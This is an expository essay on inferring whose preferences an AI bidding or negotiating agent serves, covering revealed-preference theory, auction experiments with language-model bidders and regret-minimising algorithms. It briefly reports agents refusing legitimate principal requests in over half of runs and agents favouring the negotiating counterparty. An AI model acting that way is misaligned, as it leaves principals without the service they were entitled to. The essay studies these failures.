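# Whose preferences an AI agent reveals when it bids or negotiates for someone

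## Why a delegate's choices do not say whose preferences they serve

Agents that run on large language models now bid, bargain and shop for people and firms. Some are already offered to consumers. In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi (2026) mention Pine AI, Li's employer, whose agent disputes bills over the phone, and a Google feature that calls small businesses to ask about prices. Such an agent makes many choices that its user never spelled out. Economists have long inferred people's preferences from what they buy, but an agent's bids and purchases are harder to interpret because they may reflect what the user asked for, a habit the model picked up in training, a guess about what this user would like, or a mixture. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, the economists Buchanan and Foster (2026) ask of such systems "whose preferences they impose".

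### One auction and its vocabulary

Suppose a user tells an agent that an item is worth 60 to them and asks it to bid. The sale is a first-price sealed-bid auction, in which each bidder submits one secret bid and the highest bidder wins and pays their bid. The agent faces one rival and bids 40.

The user is the *principal*, the person or firm for whom the agent acts, and the agent is the *delegate*. The *instruction* is everything the principal tells the delegate about goals, values, limits and style, which here is little more than the number 60. The *instructed preference* is the ranking of outcomes that the principal states or clearly implies in the instruction. In this ranking, winning at 35 is better than winning at 45, which is better than losing, which is better than winning at 65. The ranking does not cover how much profit the principal would give up for a better chance of winning,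 which a first-price bidder has to decide.

A model's *default* is the choice it makes when the instruction leaves a trade-off open. A *trained disposition* is a tendency in a model's choices that comes from its training and not from the instruction, such as a leaning towards safe options. Defaults often express trained dispositions, and they are easy to miss because models seldom mention them. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) gave four models a person's ranking of single items and asked which of two bundles the person would prefer, when the ranking could not determine the answer. On almost every such pair, all four models chose the bundle with the best single item. They rarely said that this rule was an assumption, and they followed it even when that bundle held one item and the other held twenty. The researchers score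 these answers as errors because the correct reply is that the person's preference cannot be determined. An economist who saw only the choices might infer a strong preference for top-ranked items.

For the seller, the auction is a *mechanism*, a set of rules that turns participants' bids or messages into an allocation and payments. A participant's *type* is its private information, usually what each outcome is worth to it. The designer has to choose the rules without knowing the types, which *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) treats as the normal condition of mechanism design. A mechanism is *incentive compatible* if it is in each participant's interest to report its true type. The first-price auction is not incentive compatible, because a bidder who bids its full value of 60 gains nothing by winning. A second-price auction, in which the winner pays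 the runner-up's bid, is incentive compatible for bidders who know what the item is worth to them.

Li and Shi use the example of a car seller who asks $15,000 but would take $12,000. The $12,000 is the seller's *reservation value*, the worst price or terms a party would still accept. If a buyer would pay up to $14,000, the *surplus*, or total gain from a deal, is $2,000, and the price divides it between buyer and seller.

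Textbook auction theory assumes that whoever has the type also chooses the bid. In the example, the value of 60 is the user's, but some of what led to the bid of 40 may come from the model.

### What a consistent record of choices proves

A *revealed preference* is a ranking of options that an observer infers from choices rather than statements. The survey *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) begins with the observation behind the idea, that someone who buys one basket of goods when another was cheaper reveals a preference for the basket they bought. Choices can contradict one another. For example, a shopper might buy four apples when apples cost $2 and pears $1, and a week later buy four pears when pears cost $2 and apples $1. Each week the other basket cost half as much, so the shopper has revealed a strict preference for apples over pears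 and for pears over apples. A shopper with stable tastes who always prefers more to less would not do this.

The contradiction can also run through a longer chain, with basket A revealed preferred to B, B to C, and C back to A. The generalised axiom of revealed preference forbids such loops when at least one link is strict. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that some well-behaved utility function, one that rises as quantities rise, fits every purchase on a finite list if and only if the list contains no forbidden loop. Such a function is an *as-if utility*, meaning that the choices fit it whether or not anything in the chooser computes it.

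The theorem shows that some function fits consistent purchases, but not whose preferences that function represents, because the proof builds it from the purchases and prices alone. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes using Afriat's theorem to test language models, and notes that many different functions can fit the same finite record and that a coherent model may still pursue the wrong objective. Tests of this kind have found high though imperfect consistency in some models, but this is not evidence for or against loyalty. A delegate will pass whether it faithfully carries out a user's stable wishes, ignores the user and follows a stable habit of its own, or maximises a fixed weighted sum of the two.

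Failing a consistency test doesn't show whose preferences a delegate serves either. If one delegate buys for both an apple lover and a pear lover, the combined record of its purchases may well contain loops even if it served both of them perfectly.

### How many bidders fit a bid of 40

A higher bid in a first-price auction wins more often but earns less when it wins. Suppose two bidders care only about average profit (they are risk-neutral), and each one's value is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 100. If the rival bids half its value, its bid is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 50. A bid of b in that range then wins with probability b/50, for an average profit of (v − b) × b/50, where v is the bidder's own value. This profit is highest at b = v/2, so bidding half is the best reply to a rival who bids half. EconPort's online economics handbook page *Bayesian Nash Equilibrium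 in First-Price Auctions* gives the general formula, derived by William Vickrey in 1961, in which each of N bidders bids (N − 1)/N times their value. A bidder with a value of 60 and one rival should therefore bid 30.

A common way to model a bidder's caution is to give a profit of x a utility of x^r, with r between 0 and 1. The smaller r is, the less a large profit is preferred to a small one. If both bidders are cautious in this way, each maximises (v − b)^r × b, and the best bid becomes v/(1 + r). With r = 0.5, a bidder with a value of 60 bids 60/1.5 = 40. A risk-neutral bidder (r = 1) with a value of 80 also bids 40, as does any other bidder for whom r = v/40 − 1, such as one with a value of 50 and r = 0.25.

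Caution can raise or lower a bid, depending on the auction's rules. When it raises the bid, *On Risk Aversion in Auctions* (Pease and Whitmeyer, 2026) explains the increase as insurance, because the bidder gives up some profit in cases they would have won anyway in return for a lower chance of losing. In a second-price auction for an item of uncertain worth, winning is the risky event, so caution lowers the bid.

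Econometricians call this an identification problem. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, defines identification as whether data can distinguish the true model from alternatives that would produce the same observations. More bids of the same kind would not help, because Campo, Guerre and colleagues (2002), in *Semiparametric Estimation of First-Price Auctions with Risk Averse Bidders*, proved that a model with constant relative risk aversion, the family to which x^r belongs, can fit any distribution of bids, and that a model from a rival family of risk-averse preferences can fit it equally well. They had to add assumptions about the form of the utility function and about how bidders' values vary with the timber on offer before they could estimate anything from United States timber auctions.

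Unlike the seller, the user knows the value was 60, so the user can rule out the bidder with a value of 80 and conclude that the delegate bid as if r were 0.5. The user still cannot tell whose caution that is, because the instruction never mentioned risk. Perhaps the user is cautious and the delegate inferred this from earlier conversations, or the model may bid two thirds of any value it is given.

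The bid of 40 also need not reflect caution. A risk-neutral delegate that mistakenly counts two rivals instead of one would put N = 3 into the formula and bid 60 × 2/3 = 40. So would a risk-neutral delegate that underrates its chances by treating a probability p of winning as p squared. Haruvy, Heinrich and Walker (2022), in *Separating probability weighting and risk aversion in first-price auctions*, start from this equivalence between distorted probabilities and risk aversion. They had 208 people bid against a computer and varied the ceiling on the computer's bids. This should not affect a risk-neutral bidder who judges probabilities correctly, but it should move risk-averse bidders and those who distort probabilities in opposite directions. They found both kinds, but 102 of the 208 people fitted neither, even when each person was allowed two departures from theory.

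A user may also deliberately misstate her value to the delegate. Suppose an item is worth 80 to a risk-neutral user who has noticed that the delegate bids two thirds of any value she reports. She wants to bid 40, so she reports 60. *Generative AI as Economic Agents* (Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins, 2024) describes the general case, in which a user who knows an agent's options and how its designer has biased its objective does best by building the opposite bias into her request. The same bid in the auctioneer's records can therefore result from a preference, a mistake or a deliberate misstatement.

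The difference matters to anyone who uses those records. A seller who takes a bid of 40 to mean a value of 80 may post a price of 70 next time, and a buyer with a value of 60 will not buy. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) points out that in a large market, independent errors that average out to zero leave prices roughly where the buyers' real wants would put them, but a bias that thousands of delegates share because they run on the same model does not average out.

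### Rival accounts of the same choice

The simplest account is that the delegate follows the instructed preference, so anything odd about the bid comes from what the user said. This doesn't fully explain the bid of 40, because the user said nothing about risk. It would if the user had added "I really don't want to lose this one".

The second possibility is that the delegate follows its own trained disposition. Buchanan and Foster found that all twelve models they tested leaned towards caution in investment choices when the instruction left the choice open. That caution would produce the 40 even if the user had not asked for it. In bargaining, the relevant habit may be helpfulness. Li and Shi attribute many failures of loyalty to training that rewards a model for pleasing whoever is talking to it, which in a negotiation is often the other side.

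A user may also want a delegate who behaves differently than they would. Hadfield and Koh recall Thomas Schelling's argument that a bargainer can gain by sending an agent who is less desperate for a deal than the bargainer is. If the user chose a stubborn model on purpose, its stubbornness serves the user even though the user never instructed it to be stubborn.

Instruction and disposition can also mix. The simplest way to write a blend is

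bid = a × (instructed value) + (1 − a) × (anchor)

where the anchor is a figure towards which a particular model leans whatever the user says, and a is the weight on the user's number. With an instructed value of 60, a bid of 40 fits a = 0.5 with an anchor of 20, or a = 0.6 with an anchor of 10, or a = 2/3 with an anchor of 0. Immorlica and colleagues separate an AI's "inherent" preferences from those that a prompt induces, and note that the inherent ones can affect how far the model follows the prompt. In the formula's terms, a may itself be a trained disposition.

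The weight a measures how strongly the bid responds to the instruction, which is not quite loyalty. In the two-bidder auction, a perfectly loyal, risk-neutral delegate has a = 0.5 and an anchor of 0, because the rules reward bidding below value. Loyalty is easier to judge from a in a second-price auction, where the loyal delegate bids the full 60 and a = 1.

The delegate may instead act on a guess about the user. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) points out that models never observe a user's true preferences, only proxies such as the prompt, the conversation so far, past behaviour and demographic details, so two users who type the same words can get different bids. The delegate may even guess what would be good for the user rather than what the user wants. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) distinguishes models that reflect people's expressed preferences from models that act as trustees,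 based on a judgement of people's best interests.

Finally, the delegate may simply err, as in the case of the miscounted rivals.

### Experiments that pull the accounts apart

One bid cannot decide among these accounts, but a delegate offers something that timber bidders do not. An experimenter can rerun it at will and change one input at a time. The accounts predict different results:

| Account | Change the instruction, keep the model | Change the model, keep the instruction | Change the person, keep the words | Leave the instruction silent |
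|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed preference | Choice follows the instruction | No change | No change | No prediction |
| Trained disposition | Little change | Choice changes | No change | The same habit appears |
| Blend | Choice moves part of the way | Weight or anchor changes | No change | The anchor shows |
| Guess about the user | Choice moves as the guess does | May change | Choice changes | Choice still varies by person |
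| Error | Depends on the error | Often changes | No change | Depends on the error |

Changing the instruction is the easiest of these tests. Suppose the user tells the same delegate that the item is worth 90. If its bid rises from 40 to 55, the blend formula gives a = 0.5 and an anchor of 20. If the bid rises to 60, the formula gives a = 2/3 and an anchor of 0, but a cautious bidder with r = 0.5 would bid the same way. The experimenter then has to change the instruction about risk. Suppose the user adds, at the original value, that only average profit matters. If the bid falls from 40 to 30, the caution was a default that the user's instruction replaced. If the bid stays at 40, either a disposition is overriding the instruction or the delegate has miscalculated.

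Different models can make different choices under the same instructions. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026) tested models that recommend one option to a group based on its members' ratings. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen 3.6 Plus picked one option and Claude Sonnet 5 picked another, although all three received the same ratings and were explicitly told that the choice was theirs. Li and Shi gave thirteen models the same briefings from principals. Nine failed the principal in at most about a fifth of runs, while three did so in more than half, mostly by refusing legitimate requests. This gap was present before the researchers added any prompt about loyalty. Two Qwen models fell on opposite sides of it, which suggests that it comes from how each release was trained rather than from which company made it.

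This test has a human precedent in financial advice. Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues (2014), in *Retail Financial Advice*, studied some 800,000 Canadian clients and more than 10,000 advisers. Clients' traits, including age and stated risk tolerance, explained 13% of the variation in the share of their portfolios held in risky assets. Adding the adviser's identity raised that to 32%. Because cautious clients might choose cautious advisers, the researchers also looked at clients who switched advisers, and the adviser still mattered a great deal. Where they could see an adviser's own portfolio, it was the best predictor of the clients' portfolios. With language models, researchers don't have to wait for clients to switch, because they can give the same client's instructions to different models.

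To test whether a delegate is guessing a user's preferences, the experimenter keeps the wording of the instruction the same and changes only the user's name, purchase history or profile. If the bids differ, the delegate used those details. Finding out whether it used them correctly requires asking the users.

Leaving a model uninstructed is difficult because the form of a question can act as an instruction. When Hosseini and colleagues included "not enough information" among the listed answers, models more often identified undetermined preferences as such. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 also tended to choose that option for some questions that had a definite answer.

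None of these comparisons alone separates a disposition from an error, since both can belong to the model and persist when the user changes. A further step is to remove likely causes of error by telling the model that it has exactly one rival and listing the chance of winning at each bid. If the bid then falls from 40 to 30, most people would call the original bid a mistake, on the assumption that a choice made with better information is closer to what the chooser wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot supply this kind of assumption. Any pattern of behaviour fits any goal, given a suitable account of how the agent plans. For example, a bidder that seeks profit and plans well behaves exactly like one that seeks losses and gets every plan backwards. Preferring simpler explanations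 does not settle which goal is right.

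## Language-model bidders that are told what an item is worth

An experimenter can supply part of the missing assumption by telling a model what an item is worth to it and what to aim for. The instructed preference is then a known number. There is no user with a different value, so any gap between the actual bid and the best one must come from the model rather than from someone deliberately misstating their value.

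In *Learning from Synthetic Labs* (2025), Shah, Zhu and colleagues ran standard auctions from economics laboratories with language models as the bidders. Their 2026 revision, *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, reports more than 1,000 auctions with five models. Three are large models that answer without extended reasoning (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash), one reasons at length before it answers (GPT-5-mini), and one is a small open model (Llama-3-8B). Usually three copies of one model bid against each other. Each copy received the rules, a randomly drawn value for the item (from $0 to $49 in the basic auctions) and the instruction that its "top priority is to place a bid that maximizes your expected profit". It then wrote a short plan and a bid.

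A delegate that follows the instruction to maximize expected profit should bid as a risk-neutral bidder would. The instruction behind the bid of 40 did not specify how to treat risk.

### The best bid in each auction

In a first-price auction with three bidders whose values are drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 49, Vickrey's formula gives a bid of two thirds of the bidder's value, or 20 for an item worth 30. This is still the best bid if the rivals bid too high, as long as each bids the same fraction k of its own value. A bid of b then beats both rivals with probability (b/49k)², so a bidder with value v makes an average profit of (v − b) × (b/49k)². Changing k changes the size of this profit, but the profit still peaks at a bid of 2v/3 for any k from 2/3 to 1.

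A bidder in a second-price auction needs no formula to find the best bid. Suppose the item is worth 30 and the highest rival bid is m. A bid of 30 wins whenever m is below 30, for a profit of 30 − m. Bidding 35 instead changes the result only if m is between 30 and 35, when the bidder wins but pays more than the item is worth. Bidding 25 changes the result only if m is between 25 and 30, when the bidder misses an item it could have bought for less than 30. Bidding one's value is therefore a *dominant strategy*, at least as good as any other bid whatever the rivals do. The argument uses no probabilities, and it holds for cautious and reckless bidders alike as long as they prefer more money to less.

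The same logic applies in an ascending clock auction, where the price rises from zero in steps and each bidder decides at every step whether to stay or leave. The last bidder left pays the price at which the runner-up dropped out, and the dominant strategy is to stay until the price reaches one's value. Shah and colleagues ran an open clock, in which bidders see each exit, and a closed clock, in which they don't. They compared both with a sealed second-price auction in which the bidders' values share a common component. A bidder with a high value can therefore expect rivals with high values, but the best bid is still the bidder's own value.

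They also ran common-value auctions, in which the item is worth the same to everyone but each bidder sees only a noisy estimate of that worth. The bidder with the highest estimate tends to win, and the highest estimate is usually too high. Bidders who don't allow for this tend to overpay, which economists call the winner's curse.

### How far the models strayed

Shah and colleagues took the average distance between a bid and the best bid, and divided it by the average best bid. The table gives the result as a percentage. A dash means there were fewer than ten usable bids.

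| Auction | People | GPT-5-mini | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | 24.8 | 0.1 | 27.6 | 27.1 | 24.1 | 38.2 |
| Second-price | 5.7 | 0.2 | 8.7 | 3.0 | 9.7 | 54.9 |
| Second-price, related values | 9.3 | 1.4 | 10.7 | 8.0 | 9.6 | 53.1 |
| Open clock, related values | 3.5 | – | 0.8 | – | 5.7 | – |
| Closed clock, related values | 5.8 | – | 0.5 | 1.3 | – | – |
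| First-price, common value | 47.6 | 30.2 | 60.0 | 59.5 | 54.1 | 53.7 |
| Second-price, common value | 18.2 | 14.8 | 40.6 | 30.9 | 27.2 | 32.3 |

The figures for people are rough because the researchers reconstructed them from published averages and frequencies, without the original bids. The common-value rows use a different benchmark, so they are comparable only with each other. GPT-5-mini has no clock results because it gave the dominant strategy outright instead of responding to each price in turn.

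GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worst in the same kinds of auction as people do. They bid worse in first-price auctions than in second-price auctions, and better in clock auctions than in sealed-bid auctions wherever there were enough clock bids to compare. But their errors often differ from people's in size and direction.

In first-price auctions, these three models mostly bid too high. Among bids more than 2% away from the benchmark, 86% of GPT-4o's were above it, as were 98% of Claude 3.5 Haiku's and 90% of Gemini's. In second-price auctions, 81% of GPT-4o's bids outside that 2% margin were too low, as were all of Gemini's. Claude overbid about two thirds of the time in second-price auctions, but like the other two, it mostly underbid when bidders' values were related.

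### Why caution does not explain the low bids

The 2025 version of the paper suggested risk aversion as one explanation for the high bids in first-price auctions. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), a review of studies that compare language models with people, still lists the auction results as consistent with the behavior of risk-averse human bidders.

First-price bids alone fit that reading. If three bidders have the utility x^r for a profit of x, each one's best bid is 2v/(2 + r). In a companion paper by some of the same researchers, GPT-4o's average first-price bid was 0.82 of its value, which corresponds to an r of about 0.44. But a bidder with any r should bid its full value in a second-price auction. *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) compared bids under three payment rules. One was a third-price auction, in which the highest bidder pays only the third-highest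 bid and bidders should bid above their value. The table shows the average bid as a share of value.

| Bidder | First-price | Second-price | Third-price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark for three risk-neutral bidders | 0.67 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.98 | 1.07 | 1.07 |

The best bid triples from the first column to the last, while the models' bids hardly change. If caution had produced GPT-4o's 0.82, its bids should have risen to 1.00 in the second column. Caution may still have contributed to the first-price bids, but it can't explain the low second-price bids.

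Some other taste, such as a dislike of buying at close to full value, doesn't seem to explain GPT-4o's sealed bids. A bidder with that taste would also leave a clock auction early, because the clock and the sealed second-price auction offer the same items at the same prices. But GPT-4o's average deviation fell from 10.7% with sealed bids to 0.5% with the closed clock, which gives bidders no extra information about their rivals. A clock reveals only the limits of bidders who drop out, since the winner never has to leave, but a stable dislike of high prices should show in those exits too. The same comparison rules out a fixed blend of the stated value and some lower anchor, because the weight on the stated value would have to differ between the two formats.

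Zhu and colleagues also told some bidders to be risk-averse, with the example that they would pay only $4 for a coin toss worth $0 or $10. In the second-price auction, where risk aversion should not affect bids, the average bid fell from $2.67 below value to $4.71 below. An instruction to be risk-seeking raised Claude 3.5 Haiku's bids to $8.40 above value and had less effect on the other models.

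The models changed their bids in response to the instruction, but the change could only hurt the person giving it. If a cautious user tells such a delegate about her caution, it bids below her value, and she will lose items that she could have bought at a profit. The lower bid doesn't reduce her risk, because a bid equal to her value can never lose her money. It is a mistake even though it responds to a real preference. An observer who sees the bid change with the instruction might easily count it as faithful service.

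### One habit for every payment rule

The plans that the models wrote before bidding suggest that the low bids come from using first-price reasoning in other auction formats. GPT-4o, with a value of $34, bid $33.90 after writing "Bid just below my value to maximize my profit if I win." This is reasonable in a first-price auction, but in a second-price auction the winner's bid doesn't set the price, so bidding below value only risks losing. GPT-4o said it would bid below value in 66% of its first-price plans, 68% of its second-price plans and 60% of its third-price plans.

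Zhu and colleagues found that when a plan named an amount, the model almost always bid close to it, with a correlation of at least 0.97 for every model. This suggests that the errors were already in the plans. Random variation in the models' answers did not explain the errors either. When Shah and colleagues lowered GPT-4o's temperature, which controls this randomness, its errors in second-price auctions did not shrink. Its deviations also showed no downward trend over 15 rounds in which it saw the outcomes of earlier auctions.

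If the low bids come from misunderstanding the payment rule, explaining the rule should raise them without any change to the goal. Zhu and colleagues added a short explanation to the second-price instructions, including the sentence "Your bid determines IF you win, not WHAT you pay." Across four models, the average gap between bid and value fell from $3.20 to $1.95. Another prompt, which made the same point about payment and described what happens after winning and after losing, cut the gap to $1.29. Each effect is statistically significant on its own, but both narrowly miss the 5% threshold after a correction for the twenty prompts the researchers tried.

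When the researchers asked the models to consider what the other players would bid, the average gap between bid and value rose from $3.16 to $3.93. Asking the models to imagine the worst case for each bid changed what they wrote but had no clear overall effect on their bids.

In the 2025 version of the Shah paper, models played better when they were told that the dominant strategy is to bid one's value, or were walked through what would happen if they changed only their own bid. They played badly when falsely told that the best strategy is to bid half their value, though they kept trying other strategies once the results showed that the advice was poor. Reminding a model of the profit goal also brought its bids closer to what theory predicts. A model that bid low because it wanted something other than profit would have had less reason to respond to a reminder or an explanation.

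Explanations do not work equally well for every model. Shah and colleagues described the sealed second-price auction as if it were a clock auction, with each bid setting the price at which the bidder would automatically drop out. With this description, the share of GPT-4o's bids within 2% of its value rose from 28% to 45%. The share fell from 62% to 37% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had been the most accurate of the three large models. It also fell from 28% to 7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which went from overbidding to mild underbidding, although its average error shrank slightly.

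The best explanation of the second-price results for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash is that both models have a trained habit of bidding below value, and that this habit is a mistake. It counts as trained because the models aren't instructed to do this and they do it under every payment rule. It is a mistake because it lowers the profit they are told to maximise, and they do it less when the rules are explained better. A utility function fitted to these bids would therefore describe a misapplied rule of thumb, and a taste estimated from the first-price bids would give wrong predictions for the other auctions.

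Reading a delegate's plans can help its user catch such a habit. *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (2026) notes that a company running a vendor's bidding agent can often read the agent's reasoning but cannot replace it. The plans are less reliable for judging whether a fix has worked. After Zhu and colleagues added the explanation about payment, none of the 600 plans repeated its central point, even though the bids improved.

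### Human bidders err in the other direction

Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they might bid badly because people do. People and the three large models without extended reasoning do err in the same direction in first-price auctions, where about two thirds of people's mistaken bids and most of the models' are too high.

The second-price auction helps test whether models copy people's bids. In John Kagel and Dan Levin's 1993 experiment with people, which Shah and colleagues use as their benchmark, 67% of bids were above the bidder's value, 27% were at it and 6% were below. A model that copied people would therefore overbid, but GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash underbid. With related values, 80% of people's stray bids were too high, while most of the five models' stray bids were too low. Claude 3.5 Haiku's overbidding in the basic second-price auction is the only result here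 that copying could explain.

The shared ranking of formats by difficulty is weak evidence of copying, because any bidder that finds complicated rules harder might produce it. Late bidding is also weak evidence. Shah and colleagues built a simplified eBay auction in which bidders could raise their maximum bids over ten periods. With a fixed closing time, the winner's last increase came in the final scheduled period in 19 of 30 auctions. Under a rule that extended the auction after a late bid, this happened in 2 of 30. People bid late on eBay in much the same way, but a bidder could also work out, without copying them, that an early bid gives rivals time to respond.

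The models may still be imitating what people write about auctions. Leaving a profit margin is common sense in many kinds of trade, and a model could learn to do it from text without ever seeing a record of second-price bids. This would explain why the models leave a margin in all of the auctions, even though it makes sense in only one. The experiments don't trace the habit to any training data, so this explanation remains a guess.

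### Bids from newer models

In auctions where each bidder knows its own value, the stronger models now make almost none of these errors. Every first-price bid by GPT-5-mini was within 2% of the risk-neutral benchmark, so it followed the instruction about expected profit with no sign of caution. Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in the second-price auction, and under the standard description their bids differed from their values by an average of 3 cents. The improvement supports the view that the older models were making mistakes, although newer models differ from older ones in more than their reasoning.

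*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reports a similar contrast between two Llama models in a mechanism that rewards truthful bids. Llama 4 Scout bid exactly its value of 90 in all 30 trials. The older and smaller Llama 3.1 8B did so once, with bids from 75 to 100. Llama 4 Scout had seemed less truthful in the first run because the researchers' code recorded the first number in its reply as the bid, and that was sometimes a step number in its reasoning. An error like this can make a data set misrepresent even the delegate's own bid.

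Evidence from matching markets, which assign people to places without using prices, supports the same conclusion. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) finds that agents strongly tend to report truthfully where truth-telling is a dominant strategy, though the strength of this tendency varies with the model and the prompt.

A change in wording can still make a strong model bid wrongly. Zhu and colleagues reworded the second-price rule without changing the auction, saying that the highest rival bid sets a "price to win" and that anyone who bids more wins and pays that price. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini kept bidding their values, but Claude Sonnet 5 went from exactly truthful bids to an average error of $8.70, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's average error rose from $0.12 to $2.24. In 145 plans, most of them written under this description, Sonnet 5 derived the best bid for a first-price auction,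 which is two thirds of its value with three bidders. The average value was $24.50, so bidding a third too low would give an average error of about $8.20, close to the observed one. Sonnet 5's goal had not changed, and its algebra was correct for the auction it thought it was in. Yet a seller who knew the real rules would take its bid of $20 for an item worth $30 as a sincere report that the item was worth $20.

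Common-value auctions are hard for language models even without a change of wording. GPT-5-mini's deviations were 30% under first-price rules and 15% under second-price rules. *How LLMs Reshape Equilibrium* also finds that ChatGPT and DeepSeek agents systematically depart from equilibrium bidding in these auctions. Caution explains GPT-4o's results especially poorly. In first-price common-value auctions, its winning bidders lost an average of $2.54 with four bidders and $5.55 with seven. A risk-averse bidder would not accept an average loss, because it could avoid any loss by bidding zero.

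## Learning bidders whose users gain by misstating their values

The language models in the auction experiments were given a true value and often bid badly. A delegate that bids well and has no tastes or habits of its own can still leave a record that misrepresents its user, because the user had a reason to give it a false value. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) studied such delegates in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*. Their delegates are simple learning algorithms, similar to those that bid for online advertisers, and they bid only to maximize profit as calculated from the reported value.

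Each user reports a value once to her algorithm, which then bids against the other users' algorithms in a long series of auctions for identical items. The user's *true preference* depends on what the item is worth to her, while her *instructed preference* depends on the value she reported. A companion paper, Kolumbus and Nisan's *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (2021), uses separate symbols for the two. The algorithm maximises profit based on the reported value, but the user's gain depends on her true value. Choosing what to report is therefore a game among the users, which Kolumbus and Nisan call a meta-game.

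### Bidding to minimise regret

*Regret* compares what a bidder earned with what it would have earned by making the same bid every time:

regret = (total profit from the best single bid) − (total profit from the actual bids)

Both totals use the bids the rivals actually made. If a bidder earned 20 over 100 auctions and the best single bid would have earned 23, its regret is 3, or 0.03 per auction. An algorithm minimises regret if this average falls to zero as the number of auctions grows.

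Kolumbus and Nisan mainly use the multiplicative weights algorithm, which gives every possible bid a weight and picks a bid at random in proportion to the weights. After each auction, it adjusts each weight according to the profit that bid would have made, so bids that would have earned more become more likely.

A user may gain by misstating their value even when the algorithm bidding for them has low regret. Low regret means that the algorithm does about as well as any fixed bid could for the value it was given, holding the rivals' bids fixed. If the rivals are learning too, their bids respond to this algorithm's bids, and therefore to the value its user reported. The user can account for this effect, which the algorithm ignores, when choosing what value to report.

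### Why exaggeration pays in a second-price auction

Suppose an item is worth 1 to one user and 0.5 to another, and both report truthfully. In the textbook second-price auction, the first user wins and pays 0.5. In Kolumbus and Nisan's simulations, the first user's algorithm wins almost every time but pays only about 0.27 on average.

The low-value algorithm bids its full value of 0.5 in at least a fixed share of auctions, because no other bid earns it more. In those auctions, the high-value algorithm loses if it bids below 0.5 but would win at a profit if it bid just above 0.5. Its weights on low bids therefore shrink quickly, and after a short early phase it nearly always bids more than 0.5.

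From then on, the low-value algorithm loses no matter what it bids. Every bid earns it zero, so its weights stop changing and its bids stay scattered between 0 and 0.5. Higher bids in that range are more common because they won more often in the early phase. The winner pays the loser's bid, which averages well below 0.5.

Kolumbus and Nisan prove this for two multiplicative-weights algorithms with different reported values. The values stay fixed, bids come in discrete steps, and neither algorithm may bid above its reported value. In the long run, the high-value algorithm's bids spread evenly between the two reported values, while the low-value algorithm still has some probability of making any bid from zero to its reported value.

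Suppose the item is worth 0.4 to a user whose rival truthfully reports 0.5. If she reports 0.4, her algorithm almost always loses and she earns next to nothing. If she reports 1, it almost always wins at an average price of about 0.27, and she gains about 0.13 per auction. Reporting only slightly more than 0.5 works less well, because her algorithm bids below 0.5 more often early on, and the rival's algorithm learns from those auctions to bid higher. In simulations of 50,000 auctions, her profit kept rising as she exaggerated more.

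The item now goes to the user who values it less, even though both algorithms worked as designed. The mechanism is incentive compatible when people bid directly, but not when they report their values to these algorithms.

### Why honesty pays in a first-price auction

In a first-price auction the winner pays its own bid, so the high-value algorithm gains most by bidding as little as it can while still winning. If its bids fall below 0.5, the low-value algorithm can win at a profit by bidding slightly more, and its weights shift towards higher bids. This keeps both algorithms' bids close to 0.5, and the high-value algorithm wins and pays about that amount.

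For the users, the first-price auction therefore works like a second-price auction, where the user with the higher report wins and pays roughly the lower report. The user with a value of 0.4 would lose about 0.1 per auction if she reported 1. A user with a value of 1 gains nothing by reporting 0.7, because the price stays near 0.5. Truthful reporting is a dominant strategy, apart from a loss that vanishes over time.

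The theorem covers two "mean-based" algorithms, which rarely choose a bid that has done clearly worse than another so far. Multiplicative weights is one of them. The theorem assumes that the long-run frequencies of bids converge, though Kolumbus and Nisan conjecture that multiplicative weights doesn't need this assumption.

Minimising regret does not by itself guarantee a price of 1 when the item is worth 1 to both users. Their algorithms could always tie, bidding 0, 0.46, 0.64 and 0.73 equally often. The average price would then be about 0.46, yet neither user could have earned more with any fixed bid. Some regret-minimising algorithms can settle into this pattern, but mean-based ones cannot.

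The bids can mislead an observer in both formats. In the second-price auction, the winner's bids range up to the value its user reported, so the observer can infer that value, but it may be false. In the first-price auction, the report is honest, but the winner bids about 0.5 whether the item is worth 0.6 or 1 to its user. A designer who sees the reports must still decide whether the reported value or the true one is the user's type.

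Switching auction formats could help a platform detect lies. If the same users moved from second-price to first-price rules, those who had exaggerated on purpose would have a reason to lower their reports. Honest users would not, nor would users who had misjudged what the item was worth to them.

### Which delegates reverse the usual advice

Dube (2026), in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, gives a general rule that the most a user can gain by misreporting is the profit from the best action any report could have produced, minus the profit from the delegate's action after an honest report. This is close to a definition, but it explains why the user's best report depends on the delegate. If a delegate simply bids the number it receives, its user should report truthfully in a second-price auction and understate her value in a first-price one, just as if she were bidding herself. With Kolumbus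 and Nisan's learning algorithms, she should instead misreport in a second-price auction and report truthfully in a first-price one.

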